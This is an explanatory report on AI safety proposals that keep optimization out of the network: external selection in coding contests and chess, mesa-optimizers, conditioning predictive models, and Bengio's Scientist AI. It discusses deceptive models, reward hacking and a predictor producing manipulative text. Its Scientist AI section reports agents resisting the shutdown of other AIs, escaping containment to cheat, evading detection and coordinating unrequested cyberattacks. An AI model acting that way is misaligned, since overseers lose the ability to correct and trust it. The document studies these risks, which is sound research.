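# Keeping optimization outside the neural network as an AI safety strategy

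## Where optimization can happen in an AI system

Most modern AI systems are built around a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well on some measure. AI safety researchers worry that this procedure could produce a network that pursues its own goals. Those goals may differ from the ones its developers intended, and nobody can simply read them off the weights.

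One proposed response is to train the network only to predict, for example, which word comes next in a text. A procedure outside the network, which people write and can follow, would then search for good answers. The simplest such procedure draws many answers from the network and keeps the best one. Proponents hope to get strong results this way without ever training a network that has goals.

Optimization here means searching among possible outputs, plans or programs for ones that score high on some criterion. This search can happen during training, inside the trained network as it runs, or in a procedure around the network.

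### A model that writes programs

Competitive programming offers an example of each. Contestants write programs to solve a set problem, and a grader runs the programs against hidden tests and awards points. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA prepared a language model for such contests and reported its score after each stage. They tested it on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which had six problems worth 600 points in total and allowed 50 submissions per problem. A gold medal required 438.3 points.

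The starting model scored 130 with one attempt per problem. Training it on 1.2 million worked solutions from another model raised the score to 280. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, then raised it to 291. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, software compiled and ran them, and each program earned a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. The procedure then adjusted the weights to make the successful programs more likely. Both stages are optimization because they search through settings of the weights. That search ends when training stops, leaving only the trained weights.

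The largest gain came from GenCorrect, a procedure that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It has the model write up to 200 programs for a problem, discards those that don't compile, sorts the rest into ten groups of similar programs, and submits one from each group. The prompt for the next round includes the grader's scores and three of the earlier programs. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. GenCorrect raised the score from 291 to 468, though this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit because 291 is the score for one attempt and 468 is the score for fifty. A larger model from the same project, using an extended version of the loop, scored 535.4 in a live run on the 2026 problems, on which the best human contestant scored 498.27.

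External selection means choosing among a model's outputs using a procedure outside its weights. The selector is whatever scores the candidates, and it may be a rule, a program, a person or another model. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed while a search uses it. The simplest kind of external selection is best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the one the selector scores highest. GenCorrect is more elaborate because it uses the results of one round to change the prompt for the next.

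Results depend heavily on the selector. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) drew 5,000 programs for every subtask of the same contest from a frozen model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared ways of choosing which programs to submit from that pool. Random selection scored 300 points, and choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277. Grouping programs by their behavior on test inputs and having the model judge the groups against each other in pairs scored 447, enough for gold.

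A network can also search while it runs. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, compared two of its systems on the 2024 olympiad. For the older one, o1-ioi, engineers had designed a selection pipeline by hand: sample 10,000 programs per subtask, cluster them by their outputs, rank the clusters and submit 50. It scored 213, where 50 random submissions would have averaged 156. The newer model, o3, had gone through more reinforcement learning and had no such pipeline. It scored 395.64, with gold at about 360. On hard problems o3 often wrote a slow brute-force program first, compared its outputs with those of a faster program, and revised the faster one when they disagreed. No engineer had specified that routine; it emerged in training. (Some external selection remained. The team picked o3's 50 submissions from 1,024 programs per problem, by the crude rule of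 taking those that had used the most computation.)

A learned optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for outputs that serve some objective. Part of o3's search is readable because the model writes its checks as text and code. A network might also search within its internal computations, which leaves no such record.

### Ways of training the model

A predictor is a model trained only to give accurate probabilities for data. Given a contest problem, a predictor of program text continues with the kind of program that tends to follow such problems in its training data, including any mistakes such programs tend to contain. Its training does not use the results of testing programs.

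End-to-end training, by contrast, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights based on the outcome of a whole task. Ficek and colleagues trained a model this way. It could produce up to 255,000 tokens (word fragments) for one problem, and the reward depended only on the final verdict on its program. Such training strengthens any line of reasoning that ends in a pass. This includes reward hacking, where the model scores high on a measure but fails the task the measure stands for, for example by writing a program that uses a trick to pass the tests.

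A system is myopic if it chooses each output for its immediate score, ignoring its effect on later outputs or on the world. A myopic program-writer submits the program most likely to pass now. It would not submit a weak program to get feedback that would help in the next round, though end-to-end training over all five rounds could reward doing so. Whether a system is myopic depends on what counts as one output. Training that scores each program separately is myopic across programs but not across the words within a program.

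Distillation trains a model on selected outputs so that it produces similar ones directly, without the selection. A developer could run GenCorrect on thousands of problems, collect the programs that passed, and train the model on them, which should make it pass more often at the first attempt. Some of NVIDIA's training data already served a related purpose, because it contained examples of the other model improving on an earlier solution, the pattern GenCorrect relies on.

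### Direct and amortized optimization

Researchers distinguish between direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization searches for a solution when a problem arrives. Amortized optimization uses many solved problems to train a function that maps a new problem straight to a solution. Most of the computation happens during training, and each later answer requires little. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) reports speedups of many orders of magnitude. GenCorrect uses direct optimization, while a network that writes a good program on its first attempt, using what it learned in training, uses amortized optimization. Distillation turns direct optimization into amortized optimization.

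Chess gives the cleanest measurements because researchers can keep the game fixed while moving the search inside or outside the network. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate the value of chess moves. Without search, its Elo rating was about 2920. They then added an external controller that ran a tree search and used the network to evaluate possible continuations. With 2,000 simulated continuations per move, the rating rose to about 3210. In a separate experiment, they trained the network on search trees written as text, so that it generated a tree and a final choice in a single output, without a controller. This version also played better when it searched more.

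Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search tree entirely. They used Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches, to assign values to 15.3 billion moves, and trained a network to predict those values. The network played the legal move with the highest predicted value and reached a rating of 2895 against humans online, which is grandmaster level. Amortization captured much of the search but not all of it. In a tournament among programs, the network rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the values.

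Beren Millidge argues in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that the difference matters for safety. With enough extra computation, a direct optimizer can behave arbitrarily differently from anything seen before. An amortized system tends to stay near the solutions in its training data, so its behavior should be easier to forecast. Commenters on the essay doubted that this makes amortized systems benign, because training might produce a direct optimizer inside the network and people can easily build one around it. External selection deliberately puts a direct optimizer of limited reach around an amortized predictor.

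### The first statement of the strategy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) raises the idea that search outside the network could substitute for search inside it. The paper introduced the term mesa-optimizer for what this report calls a learned optimizer. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches through possibilities and scores them by an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap does not qualify, however well it keeps water in a bottle, because it does not search for anything.

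The danger is that training selects a network for its outputs, without any check on its internal objective. The paper gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in a maze where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically there, so training cannot favor one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that seeks red things would competently pursue the furniture instead of the doors.

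"Hard-coded optimization" appears in two short passages as a partial remedy. In one, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers write the search algorithm themselves and let the network supply only the objective (the scores). The more search the explicit algorithm performs, the less the network needs to perform implicitly, and the less training favors a learned optimizer. Their example is a hand-written tree search like those used in chess.

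If a network only predicts the score that a search optimizes, developers can train that prediction directly. For example, a network could estimate whether a program will pass its tests, while ordinary code searches for programs with high estimates. Training then penalizes every wrong estimate, even one that leads the search to a good program. But many scoring functions can fit the same training data and disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so the objective remains underdetermined there. Hubinger and colleagues say that the approach does not by itself guarantee alignment.

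In this arrangement, code provides the candidates and the network scores them, whereas in best-of-N with a predictor, the network provides the candidates and the selector scores them. In both, the search runs in code that people wrote.

### A toy model of the pull toward inner search

Why would training produce a learned optimizer at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the remaining possibilities in half. Suppose a network will face N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, x the optimization that the network performs by its own search in each situation, and f(x) the part of P that training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search. The rest, P − f(x), goes into tuning ready-made responses, and training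 has to spread it over all N situations. Each situation then receives a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest.

The paper doesn't specify f. If, for illustration, f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the total peaks where the gain from an extra bit of inner search equals the resulting loss in tuning. This happens when 2x/N = 1, or x = N/2.

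| Situations (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation | Total | Total with no inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |

Inner search adds 0.25% with ten situations and 25% with a hundred. Tuning becomes less worthwhile as the number of situations grows because its benefit is spread across more of them, while a general ability to search applies fully in every situation the network encounters.

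Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and readers of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, challenged several of them. One pointed out that situations rarely need completely distinct policies, giving the example of the language model GPT-2, which did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. The more situations one policy serves, the smaller the effective N and the weaker the pressure toward inner search. Another objected that search generalizes well only if the searcher knows its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences, which a learned optimizer might not.

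The sharpest dispute was over whether a network has to search to play chess well. The paper had suggested that a plain network that played well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. A commenter replied that a large enough set of learned rules of thumb might be enough. The searchless player of Ruoss and colleagues plays at grandmaster level without an explicit search when the network is in use, but its rating alone is not enough to determine whether the network searches internally. Another commenter described a game for which rules of thumb seem not to be enough. Players take turns adding a letter to a string, a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after every turn, and the first bit of the final result decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no pattern to learn, so a player seemingly has to search.

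The formula has no term for search outside the network, so this report adds one. Let e be the optimization, in bits, that an external procedure such as best-of-N contributes in each situation. The total becomes (P − f(x))/N + x + e. Since e does not depend on x, it raises the total equally for every x, and the best x is still 5 for N = 10 and 50 for N = 100. Taken literally, then, the model does not support the suggestion that explicit search reduces the need for implicit search.

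The suggestion depends on diminishing returns to optimization and a penalty for inner computation, both of which the formula leaves out. Diminishing returns are plausible, since a program that already passes every test gains nothing from further search. Suppose that performance grows with the natural logarithm of the total, and take N = 100. With no external search, the best amount of inner search, x = 50, improves performance by 0.22. With e = 900, the best x is still 50, but training gains only 0.02 by reaching it. Suppose also that each bit of inner search carries a penalty of 0.005, because it takes time and computing power. The best x then drops to about 21 without external search and to zero with e = 900.

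A cost without diminishing returns would lower the best x by the same amount whatever the value of e. So in this model a fixed amount of external search weakens the pressure for inner search only if returns diminish, and it changes the best x only if inner computation is costly as well. (Cost can be enough by itself when inner and external search compete for one computing budget, but then e is no longer a constant.)

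External search can relieve the pressure toward inner search only if it runs during training. Ficek and colleagues rewarded individual programs during reinforcement learning and applied GenCorrect to the finished model, so it could not have reduced any such pressure from training.

### The claimed benefits

Proponents of keeping optimization outside the network claim three benefits, one of which is that the network will have no goals. If explicit code does the searching, training is less likely to produce a learned optimizer, and a network without an objective cannot have a wrong one. However, Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that even a network that only predicts human behavior might need something close to human judgment, including motives.

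Best-of-N also limits how far selection can amplify bad outputs, because it returns only what the model could already produce. If one output in a million is dangerous, a selector that picks from 1,000 samples will return a dangerous one at most about once in 1,000 runs, even if it picks a dangerous output whenever one is available. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since it can keep raising the probability of whatever scores well.

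The remaining benefit is that people can inspect the selection process. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes*, a forum post on safe uses of optimization, recommends feeding an opaque model's output into a well-understood procedure for choosing actions, rather than training the whole system end to end. Its example is a network that builds a 3D model of a scene from camera footage. Engineers can check the 3D model against the real scene before ordinary software plans a route through it. How much people can inspect depends on the selector. A test suite is code they can read, whereas the system of Samadi and colleagues used a language model to judge which programs were better. Anyone can see which program won each comparison, but the reasons lie partly in the weights of another opaque network.

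## The case for conditioning a predictor and leaving the rest to ordinary software

A predictor continues a text with what would probably come next, which is often mediocre work. Keeping optimization out of the weights requires getting better work without rewarding the predictor for results. One proposal is to describe a situation in which good work is likely and have the predictor continue with what people in that situation would write. Another is to embed the predictor in conventional software that controls when it runs and checks its output.

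### Conditioning

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world as seen through a "camera". The camera is the whole process that turns events into training data, in which people write things, websites publish them, and a developer collects and filters the pages. To predict what the camera will record, a good predictor has to infer the state of the world behind the text, including who is writing and why.

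Conditioning means supplying an observation and sampling from the predictions that follow from it. It replaces p(x), the model's probability for a text x, with p(x | c), the probability for x given that c was also observed. The observation can change predictions about the past as well as the future. If somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. Likewise, if a prompt shows a researcher starting a project, the predictor has to estimate what happened over the next year in order to predict the results at the end of it.

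The paper tests this on a version of GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists, which is what a document with that title would probably say. Under the heading "ARC Technical Report: A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (ARC is an alignment research organization), it instead wrote the opening of a report that claimed to have one. The new heading changed the kind of author the model was predicting, but it could not supply knowledge the model lacked, and the opening was generic.

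Developers can condition a predictor only on observations, such as what a camera records. They can ask about worlds in which a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but they have no direct way to ask about worlds in which the diamond is really there. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues therefore warn against one obvious kind of external search, in which code lists possible actions, the predictor forecasts the result of each, and the code picks the action with the best forecast. Such a search could choose an action that only makes people look happy on camera. They would rather have the model predict people doing useful work, such as AI safety research, so that any planning in the output is human planning.

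### Why the predictor has to be myopic

This plan requires a predictor that makes the best prediction it can each time, without considering how that output affects later predictions. A predictor that maximized long-run accuracy might instead choose early outputs that make later predictions easier. It could even steer events to make the world more predictable, which is dangerous because, as the paper points out, dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

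Myopia also makes deception less likely. A deceptive model here means one that performs well in training so that developers will deploy it, then pursues a different goal. This strategy only helps a model that has a goal about the future, and training a model to predict the next word does not directly reward having such a goal.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues put more weight on simplicity. They ask how much information a network needs to represent a goal, assuming it already has a good model of the world. A goal such as satisfying human preferences takes a lot. A deceptive model could have a much simpler goal and work out during training what its developers want to see, so a training process that favors simple solutions may favor deception. Accurate prediction is about as simple as a goal can be, which removes most of the deceptive model's advantage in simplicity. Some of the advantage remains,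 because the predictor must also represent what counts as its camera in unfamiliar circumstances. They conclude that prediction poses the easiest problem of this kind they know of, but they still recommend inspecting the network's internals. Their proposal takes ordinary language-model training as given, whereas Scientist AI, another proposal for a predictor without goals, would change the training.

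Deception requires a model to know that it is a system in training, and the paper argued that this knowledge does little to improve next-word prediction. Jacob Pfau objected in a comment on the forum version of the chapter that developers filter their training data ever more strictly, so a model that understands the filtering will predict better. Hubinger agreed that such knowledge matters in predictive training, but thought it matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model acts in the world.

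A myopic predictor, which optimizes only the accuracy of its current forecast, can still have an incentive to influence events. Suppose traders see its forecast of a share price. A forecast of a fall sets off selling and comes true 95% of the time, while a forecast of a rise comes true 70% of the time. The predictor maximizes its expected accuracy by forecasting the fall, and the forecast helps cause the fall. To avoid this, the paper suggests asking only about the past or about worlds without powerful AI.

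### Three ways to impose a condition

Prompting a predictor conditions it on the data-collection process having recorded a particular text. This is easy to do, but the model may treat the text as fiction, or as a prompt written to get an answer. Training on texts with genuine dates and web addresses would help, because developers could then specify the source in the condition.

Developers often want any text that passes some test but cannot write an example. They can then use rejection sampling, a form of external selection with a pass-or-fail selector, which draws outputs until one passes. This samples exactly from p(x | pass) without changing the weights. If 1% of outputs pass, it needs 100 draws on average.

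Reinforcement learning can impose the same condition by changing the weights. Developers often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution q has moved from the original p. Training then tries to maximize

average reward under q − β × KL(q‖p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues draw on a result by Korbak and colleagues, who showed that the best possible q is a Bayesian update of the original predictor:

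q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Here r(x) is the reward for output x. Take a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and an original model that passes 1% of the time. The formula then gives these pass rates:

| Penalty strength β | Pass rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |
| approaching 0 | approaching 100% |

As β approaches zero, q approaches the distribution that rejection sampling produces, which lies ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the original. In theory, reinforcement learning is therefore another way of conditioning, and after training it takes much less compute to use than rejection sampling because nearly every sample passes.

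The formula describes an optimum that real training may never reach. A reader of *Interactions with other approaches*, the chapter that makes this argument, suspected that developers use far weaker penalties than a proper update requires, as if the model had seen each training example 50 times. The chapter also treats sampling from a model, keeping the high-scoring outputs and doing supervised training on them as essentially the same as reinforcement learning. If so, distilling selected outputs into a model gives up whatever protection the developer gained by selecting outside the weights.

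### Is a fine-tuned model still a predictor?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a language model for outputs that people, or a model trained on their judgments, rate highly. According to the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, but its predictions are now conditioned on something like "the author of this text is helpful". If so, developers can reason about the model by asking what situation it is predicting. If RLHF instead produces an agent that pursues reward or some other goal, choosing a safer condition offers no protection.

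Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. First, a model that predicts people must already contain machinery for predicting how they plan. Training that rewards only the behavior of one helpful character could remove the rest of the prediction and leave the planning machinery in direct control of the output. The second way again concerns simplicity. A prompted model gets its condition from the prompt, but a fine-tuned model has to store the condition in its weights, and a complicated condition might take more storage than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward.

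Mixing ordinary predictive training into RLHF, or penalizing KL divergence, should make it harder for training to remove the rest of the prediction, because the model must still be able to predict in general. Neither method lets a developer determine whether the result is a predictor or an agent, because a deceptive agent can behave just like a predictor during tests, and a predictor conditioned on an agent's behavior will look like an agent. The paper proposes some indirect tests, such as checking whether a prompt can always get the original model to do what the fine-tuned one does.

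Fine-tuned models often settle on one kind of high-reward answer, whereas an exact Bayesian update would keep equally good alternatives in their original proportions. The paper treats this as a hint that there may be other differences, and adds that a narrower range of outputs might even be safer.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the condition would still be ambiguous. Training for helpfulness might yield a predictor of a helpful AI or of an AI that pretends to be helpful, because both earn the same reward. Rewarding pictures that contain a cat corresponds to a clear condition, but rewarding beautiful pictures might correspond to a more beautiful world or to an author who flatters the judge.

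The paper assumed that developers spend most of their computing power on predictive training and use fine-tuning mainly to bring out abilities the model already has. This fits RLHF in 2023 better than the long reinforcement learning behind a model like o3, which learned in training to write and check brute-force programs. As such training continues, the fact that the model began as a predictor guarantees less about the result.

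### A predictor of the wrong author

The danger that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss at greatest length arises even with a perfect predictor. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Similarly, a request for research far beyond what people are likely to produce may lead a predictor to infer that an AI wrote it. If that AI would probably be misaligned, the predictor will output its best guess at what a misaligned AI would write, including text meant to manipulate the reader. The predictor needs neither bad goals nor superhuman ability for this. A human researcher trying to write what a malicious superintelligence would write would also be a poor source of advice.

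A small calculation shows when the problem sets in. Let a be the probability, according to the predictor, that a misaligned superintelligence already exists and would fake whatever observation the developers ask for. Let h be the probability that people would produce that observation. When both are small, the share of predictions that come from the AI is about a/(a + h). With a at one in a million:

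| Chance that people produce it (h) | Share written by the misaligned AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 91% |

Some of the paper's remedies try to lower the probability a. Developers could condition on events that would hold back AI, such as a disaster at the factories that make advanced chips, or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. But conditioning on future events can't lower a below the predictor's estimate of the probability that such an AI already exists. Training only on older data would lower that estimate, but would discard much of the available text. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, though a misaligned AI could still manipulate what people write.

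Developers can also keep h high by splitting a problem into parts that people could plausibly solve in a short time and running the parts separately. They should not use one answer as the start of the next question, because people are less likely to produce a year's worth of research overnight than over a year. This advice conflicts with search loops like GenCorrect, which put earlier outputs into the next prompt. The risk is small for contest programs, which people write all the time, and larger for the research that the paper discusses.

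Rejection sampling has an advantage over prompting here that the paper does not discuss. In the last row of the table, an acceptable text turns up about once in 900,000 draws, so a search that stops after 1,000 draws will nearly always return nothing instead of the misaligned AI's text. With a prompt, a user can impose an equally improbable condition just by typing it.

Developers could also ask less of the predictor by trying conditions that are each less probable than the last and stopping once the work no longer improves. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues accept that conditioning cannot safely yield more than some conceivable group of people could achieve, perhaps over five years in perfect circumstances. They hope this is enough to work out how to align the more capable systems that follow.

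### Goals in the text and goals in the model

A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby's entry in a contest on corrigibility, centers on the distinction between goal-seeking in a model's output and goal-seeking by the model itself. A predictor that continues a crime novel may write out a murderer's careful plan. The plan serves the murderer's goal, but the predictor has only estimated what the novel would say. The model itself would be seeking a goal if it distorted its probabilities to bring about something beyond the current prediction, for instance by favoring words that make readers less likely to switch it off.

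Training on prediction penalizes such distortion directly. Suppose a sentence continues with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 because "yes" serves some further purpose. Its average loss on that word rises by 0.02 nats. The penalty recurs wherever the bias affects predictions on the training data, and it pushes the probability back toward 0.5. Reinforcement learning on a distant outcome has no comparable check on the intermediate steps.

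porby calls a model goal agnostic if no such bias appears on any input. Its outputs may pursue all sorts of goals, depending on what it is predicting, but the model favors none of them. A model like this has no reason to resist shutdown, and no reason to hide its internal computations from researchers. Even while predicting a schemer, it should represent the scheme openly enough for good tools to find it.

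The loss can only correct errors that show up in training. Some predictions, like the one about the share price, influence their own outcome, and a fixed set of old texts contains no correct answer for them. A model could also predict perfectly throughout training and reveal a goal only later. porby considers this very unlikely to develop under constant pressure for accuracy, because the goal would have to appear suddenly in a model already competent enough to hide it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are less confident, so they want to inspect the network.

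porby suggests a test. Cut many texts in half, have the model write new second halves, and score the originals and the continuations on a range of possible goals. If the continuations consistently serve some goal better than the originals do, the model may be favoring it. Nobody can check every possible goal, and porby had not run the tests by the contest deadline.

### Ordinary software on the outside

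In porby's design, conventional software runs the system and calls the predictor only for tasks that the software cannot do itself. The software converts each answer into a format it can verify and constrain before acting on it. Shutdown is then an ordinary engineering problem, because the controlling program can stop running. If the predictor has started dangerous machinery, a safe shutdown takes more steps, and the software can use the predictor to help plan them.

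This design uses less optimization than best-of-N with a large N. porby distrusts any procedure that searches a wide space for the highest score, because such a search tends to find something strange. porby says the outer program does not need to search this way. It can accept an answer that passes its checks without looking for the best one.

The protection depends on how good the checks are. Software can run a program against tests or verify a formal proof, but it has no comparable way to check a long plan for hidden dangers. porby concedes that even an ideal predictor can output covertly dangerous instructions, and argues that getting them would take more than one careless step. But the calculation above suggests that for very ambitious requests, a single improbable condition may be enough.

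One commenter on the essay agreed that predictors are much safer than systems with goals, but expected developers to turn predictors into agents anyway, because agents can finish tasks without a person approving every step. The commenter still thought an agent built around a predictor would be easier to align.

### Training with quality labels

Raw predictors are awkward to use, and porby wants to improve them without RLHF. porby notes that GPT-4's probabilities on a test of general knowledge became less accurate after fine-tuning, and suspects this is partly because a single reward combines many qualities, so training can sacrifice whatever the reward omits.

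The alternative builds on the decision transformer, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2021, which learns to predict sequences of actions labelled with the reward that followed. To get good actions, the user supplies a high reward as the label. In chess, the label works like a skill setting, so the same network can play well or badly on request. porby would label ordinary text in the same way, with a separate marker for each quality. A user could then request high niceness and low correctness and get a friendly but incorrect answer. This requires the network to learn niceness and correctness as separate properties.

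Training on labelled text moves selection into the weights but leaves the choice of objective outside. In principle, a model that has learned the labels well samples from p(x | good), the distribution that rejection sampling would produce with the same judge. It needs one draw where rejection sampling might need hundreds, so labelling is a form of amortized optimization. The user still chooses the objective, because they set the label each time and can leave it out. The network also keeps learning from bad texts under bad labels, so training does not push every output toward a high score.

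The case is less clear when the label records a distant result, such as winning a game. To predict a winner's moves, the network may have to work out which moves lead to a win, possibly by searching internally. porby replies that this is just one more condition on a prediction, and that the model need not have winning as a goal. That answers the worry about goals, but people still could not inspect a search that happens inside the network.

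The separation weakens further if developers repeatedly label a model's own outputs, train on them and draw new outputs under the best label, because the meaning of "good" can drift toward whatever the judge overrates. This process is close to the training on selected outputs that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues equate with reinforcement learning. porby says that such loops should bring out existing abilities and should not be the main source of new ones. Labels let a careful user request exactly the level of performance the model can deliver, but Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues also see a hazard in them, because a careless user can request a level far above anything in the training data.

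porby would go on to compress whole prompts. A developer could write 30,000 tokens of instructions, record what the model produces with them, and train it to respond in the same way to a single marker. This is close to distillation, and it trades some visibility for speed. Anyone can read 30,000 tokens of instructions, but the meaning of the marker lies in the weights.

### The dispute over waiting for a larger predictor

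Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, returned to the subject a year later in *The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024). Hudson reports that the earlier paper gained little traction and that most of its authors had shifted their focus, but considers its arguments as strong as ever. Hudson also suggests a simpler use for a predictor, in which a person proposes plans, the model forecasts their results, and the person judges the forecasts.

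A commenter called the safety proposal extremely dubious, arguing that conditioning can beat RLHF only if developers understand which condition they are imposing. The commenter expected that in practice developers would try prompts and keep the ones that seemed to work. Most of the optimization would then happen without anyone understanding it, as in reinforcement learning. The commenter also doubted that conditions people can understand would perform as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

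The comparison with reinforcement learning is partly right. Choosing the best of 1,000 prompts applies only about 10 bits of selection and doesn't change the weights, so it cannot train a goal into the network. But it hides what the model is predicting, and a prompt can change the outputs much more than choosing among 1,000 samples can. The objection is therefore stronger against the plan to predict carefully chosen worlds than against porby's design, which relies on goal agnosticism and on checking the answers.

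The critic's other main argument was that restricting developers to conditioning could delay AI's help with safety research. Suppose that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, could speed up this research tenfold if developers used every available method to draw out its abilities. Developers restricted to conditioning might have to wait for GPT-8, which would be smarter and therefore more dangerous, to get the same benefit. Coordinating such a wait would also be hard.

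Hudson accepted most of the criticism as it applied to the models of the time and agreed that larger models are riskier, but expected developers to build them anyway. Deception under RLHF would then become a more serious possibility, and the problems of powerful predictors would need solutions however the predictors were used. This is a good reason to study those problems, but not to avoid fine-tuning a smaller model that could already do the work. The critic restated that point and got no further answer in the thread.

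According to Hudson's essay, a larger risk is that nobody will use predictors this way. A developer could turn a superhuman predictor into an agent by adding only some code that proposes actions and scores their predicted results. Superhuman predictors and agents would therefore arrive at about the same time, and the first developer to reach that point would have to deliberately choose the predictor over the agent.

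## The case for a predictor trained to have no goals: Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published in February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and his colleagues argued that the leading AI companies were risking catastrophe by building general-purpose agents. These agents plan and act on their own across almost every task people can do. The paper proposed building a system without goals instead, called Scientist AI. That June, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

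Scientist AI requires training a new model from scratch, on relabelled data, to estimate whether statements are true, whereas *Conditioning Predictive Models* looked for safe ways to use an ordinary language model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) gives the most detailed version of the design, along with a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor.

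### Where unintended goals come from

In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio traced unintended goals to both stages of today's training. Models first learn to imitate human text, and Bengio thinks they also pick up people's drives to survive and to protect one another. He points to models that disobeyed instructions in order to keep people from shutting down other AI systems, a very human behavior that earns a model no obvious reward.

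Reinforcement learning then rewards results. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any result, so this training can strengthen a tendency to seek them, as well as reward hacking. Bengio once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil."

Rewarding a predictor for accuracy over the long run would create the same problem, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* warned. Bengio therefore wants the predictor to learn only from a fixed record of the past.

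By September 2026 there were more serious cases. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had requested. These incidents are evidence of unintended goals, but we can't use them to distinguish the effects of Bengio's two causes, because today's agents go through both kinds of training.

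### What the predictor estimates

The predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true if x is. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05, to use an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. Training pushes Q toward this target:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is a dataset of n observations, and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. P_n is the Bayesian posterior, the prior updated on D_n. The prior covers causal models, which are programs describing how some facts cause others, and it favors short programs. A statement therefore gets a high probability when the simplest explanations of the data imply it.

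Nobody can compute P_n exactly, so the network approximates it. Although P_n itself can be wrong, Bengio and colleagues call it honest in the narrow sense that it depends only on the prior and the data, not on what anyone will do with the answer.

### Separating facts from what people said

Most text doesn't come with a label saying whether it is true. "Epistemic contextualization" rewrites the training data so that every record takes one of two forms. Bengio and colleagues use a claim from the Flat Earth Society as an example:

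| Form | Wording | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Communication act | In 2025, the Flat Earth Society claimed on its FAQ page that the ground is always speeding upward at 9.8 m/s² | An observation, and a true one |
| Factual statement | The ground is always speeding upward at 9.8 m/s² | A hypothesis whose probability the predictor must estimate |

Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven results enter the dataset as facts. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, with its source and date. Whenever a record reports a claim, training also makes the predictor assign a probability to the claim being true, since its truth is one possible reason someone made it.

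Repeating a claim then does little to make it more probable. Suppose the society would publish its sentence with probability 0.9 whether or not the sentence was true. By Bayes' rule, finding the sentence on the society's website doesn't change the probability that it is true, and neither does finding a thousand copies of the page. An ordinary language model trained on those thousand copies would become more likely to write the sentence.

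The two forms also address a limit of the approach in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where developers could ask what a camera would show but not whether the diamond was really in the vault. With Scientist AI, they could ask whether the diamond is there, provided the factual form means what they think it means.

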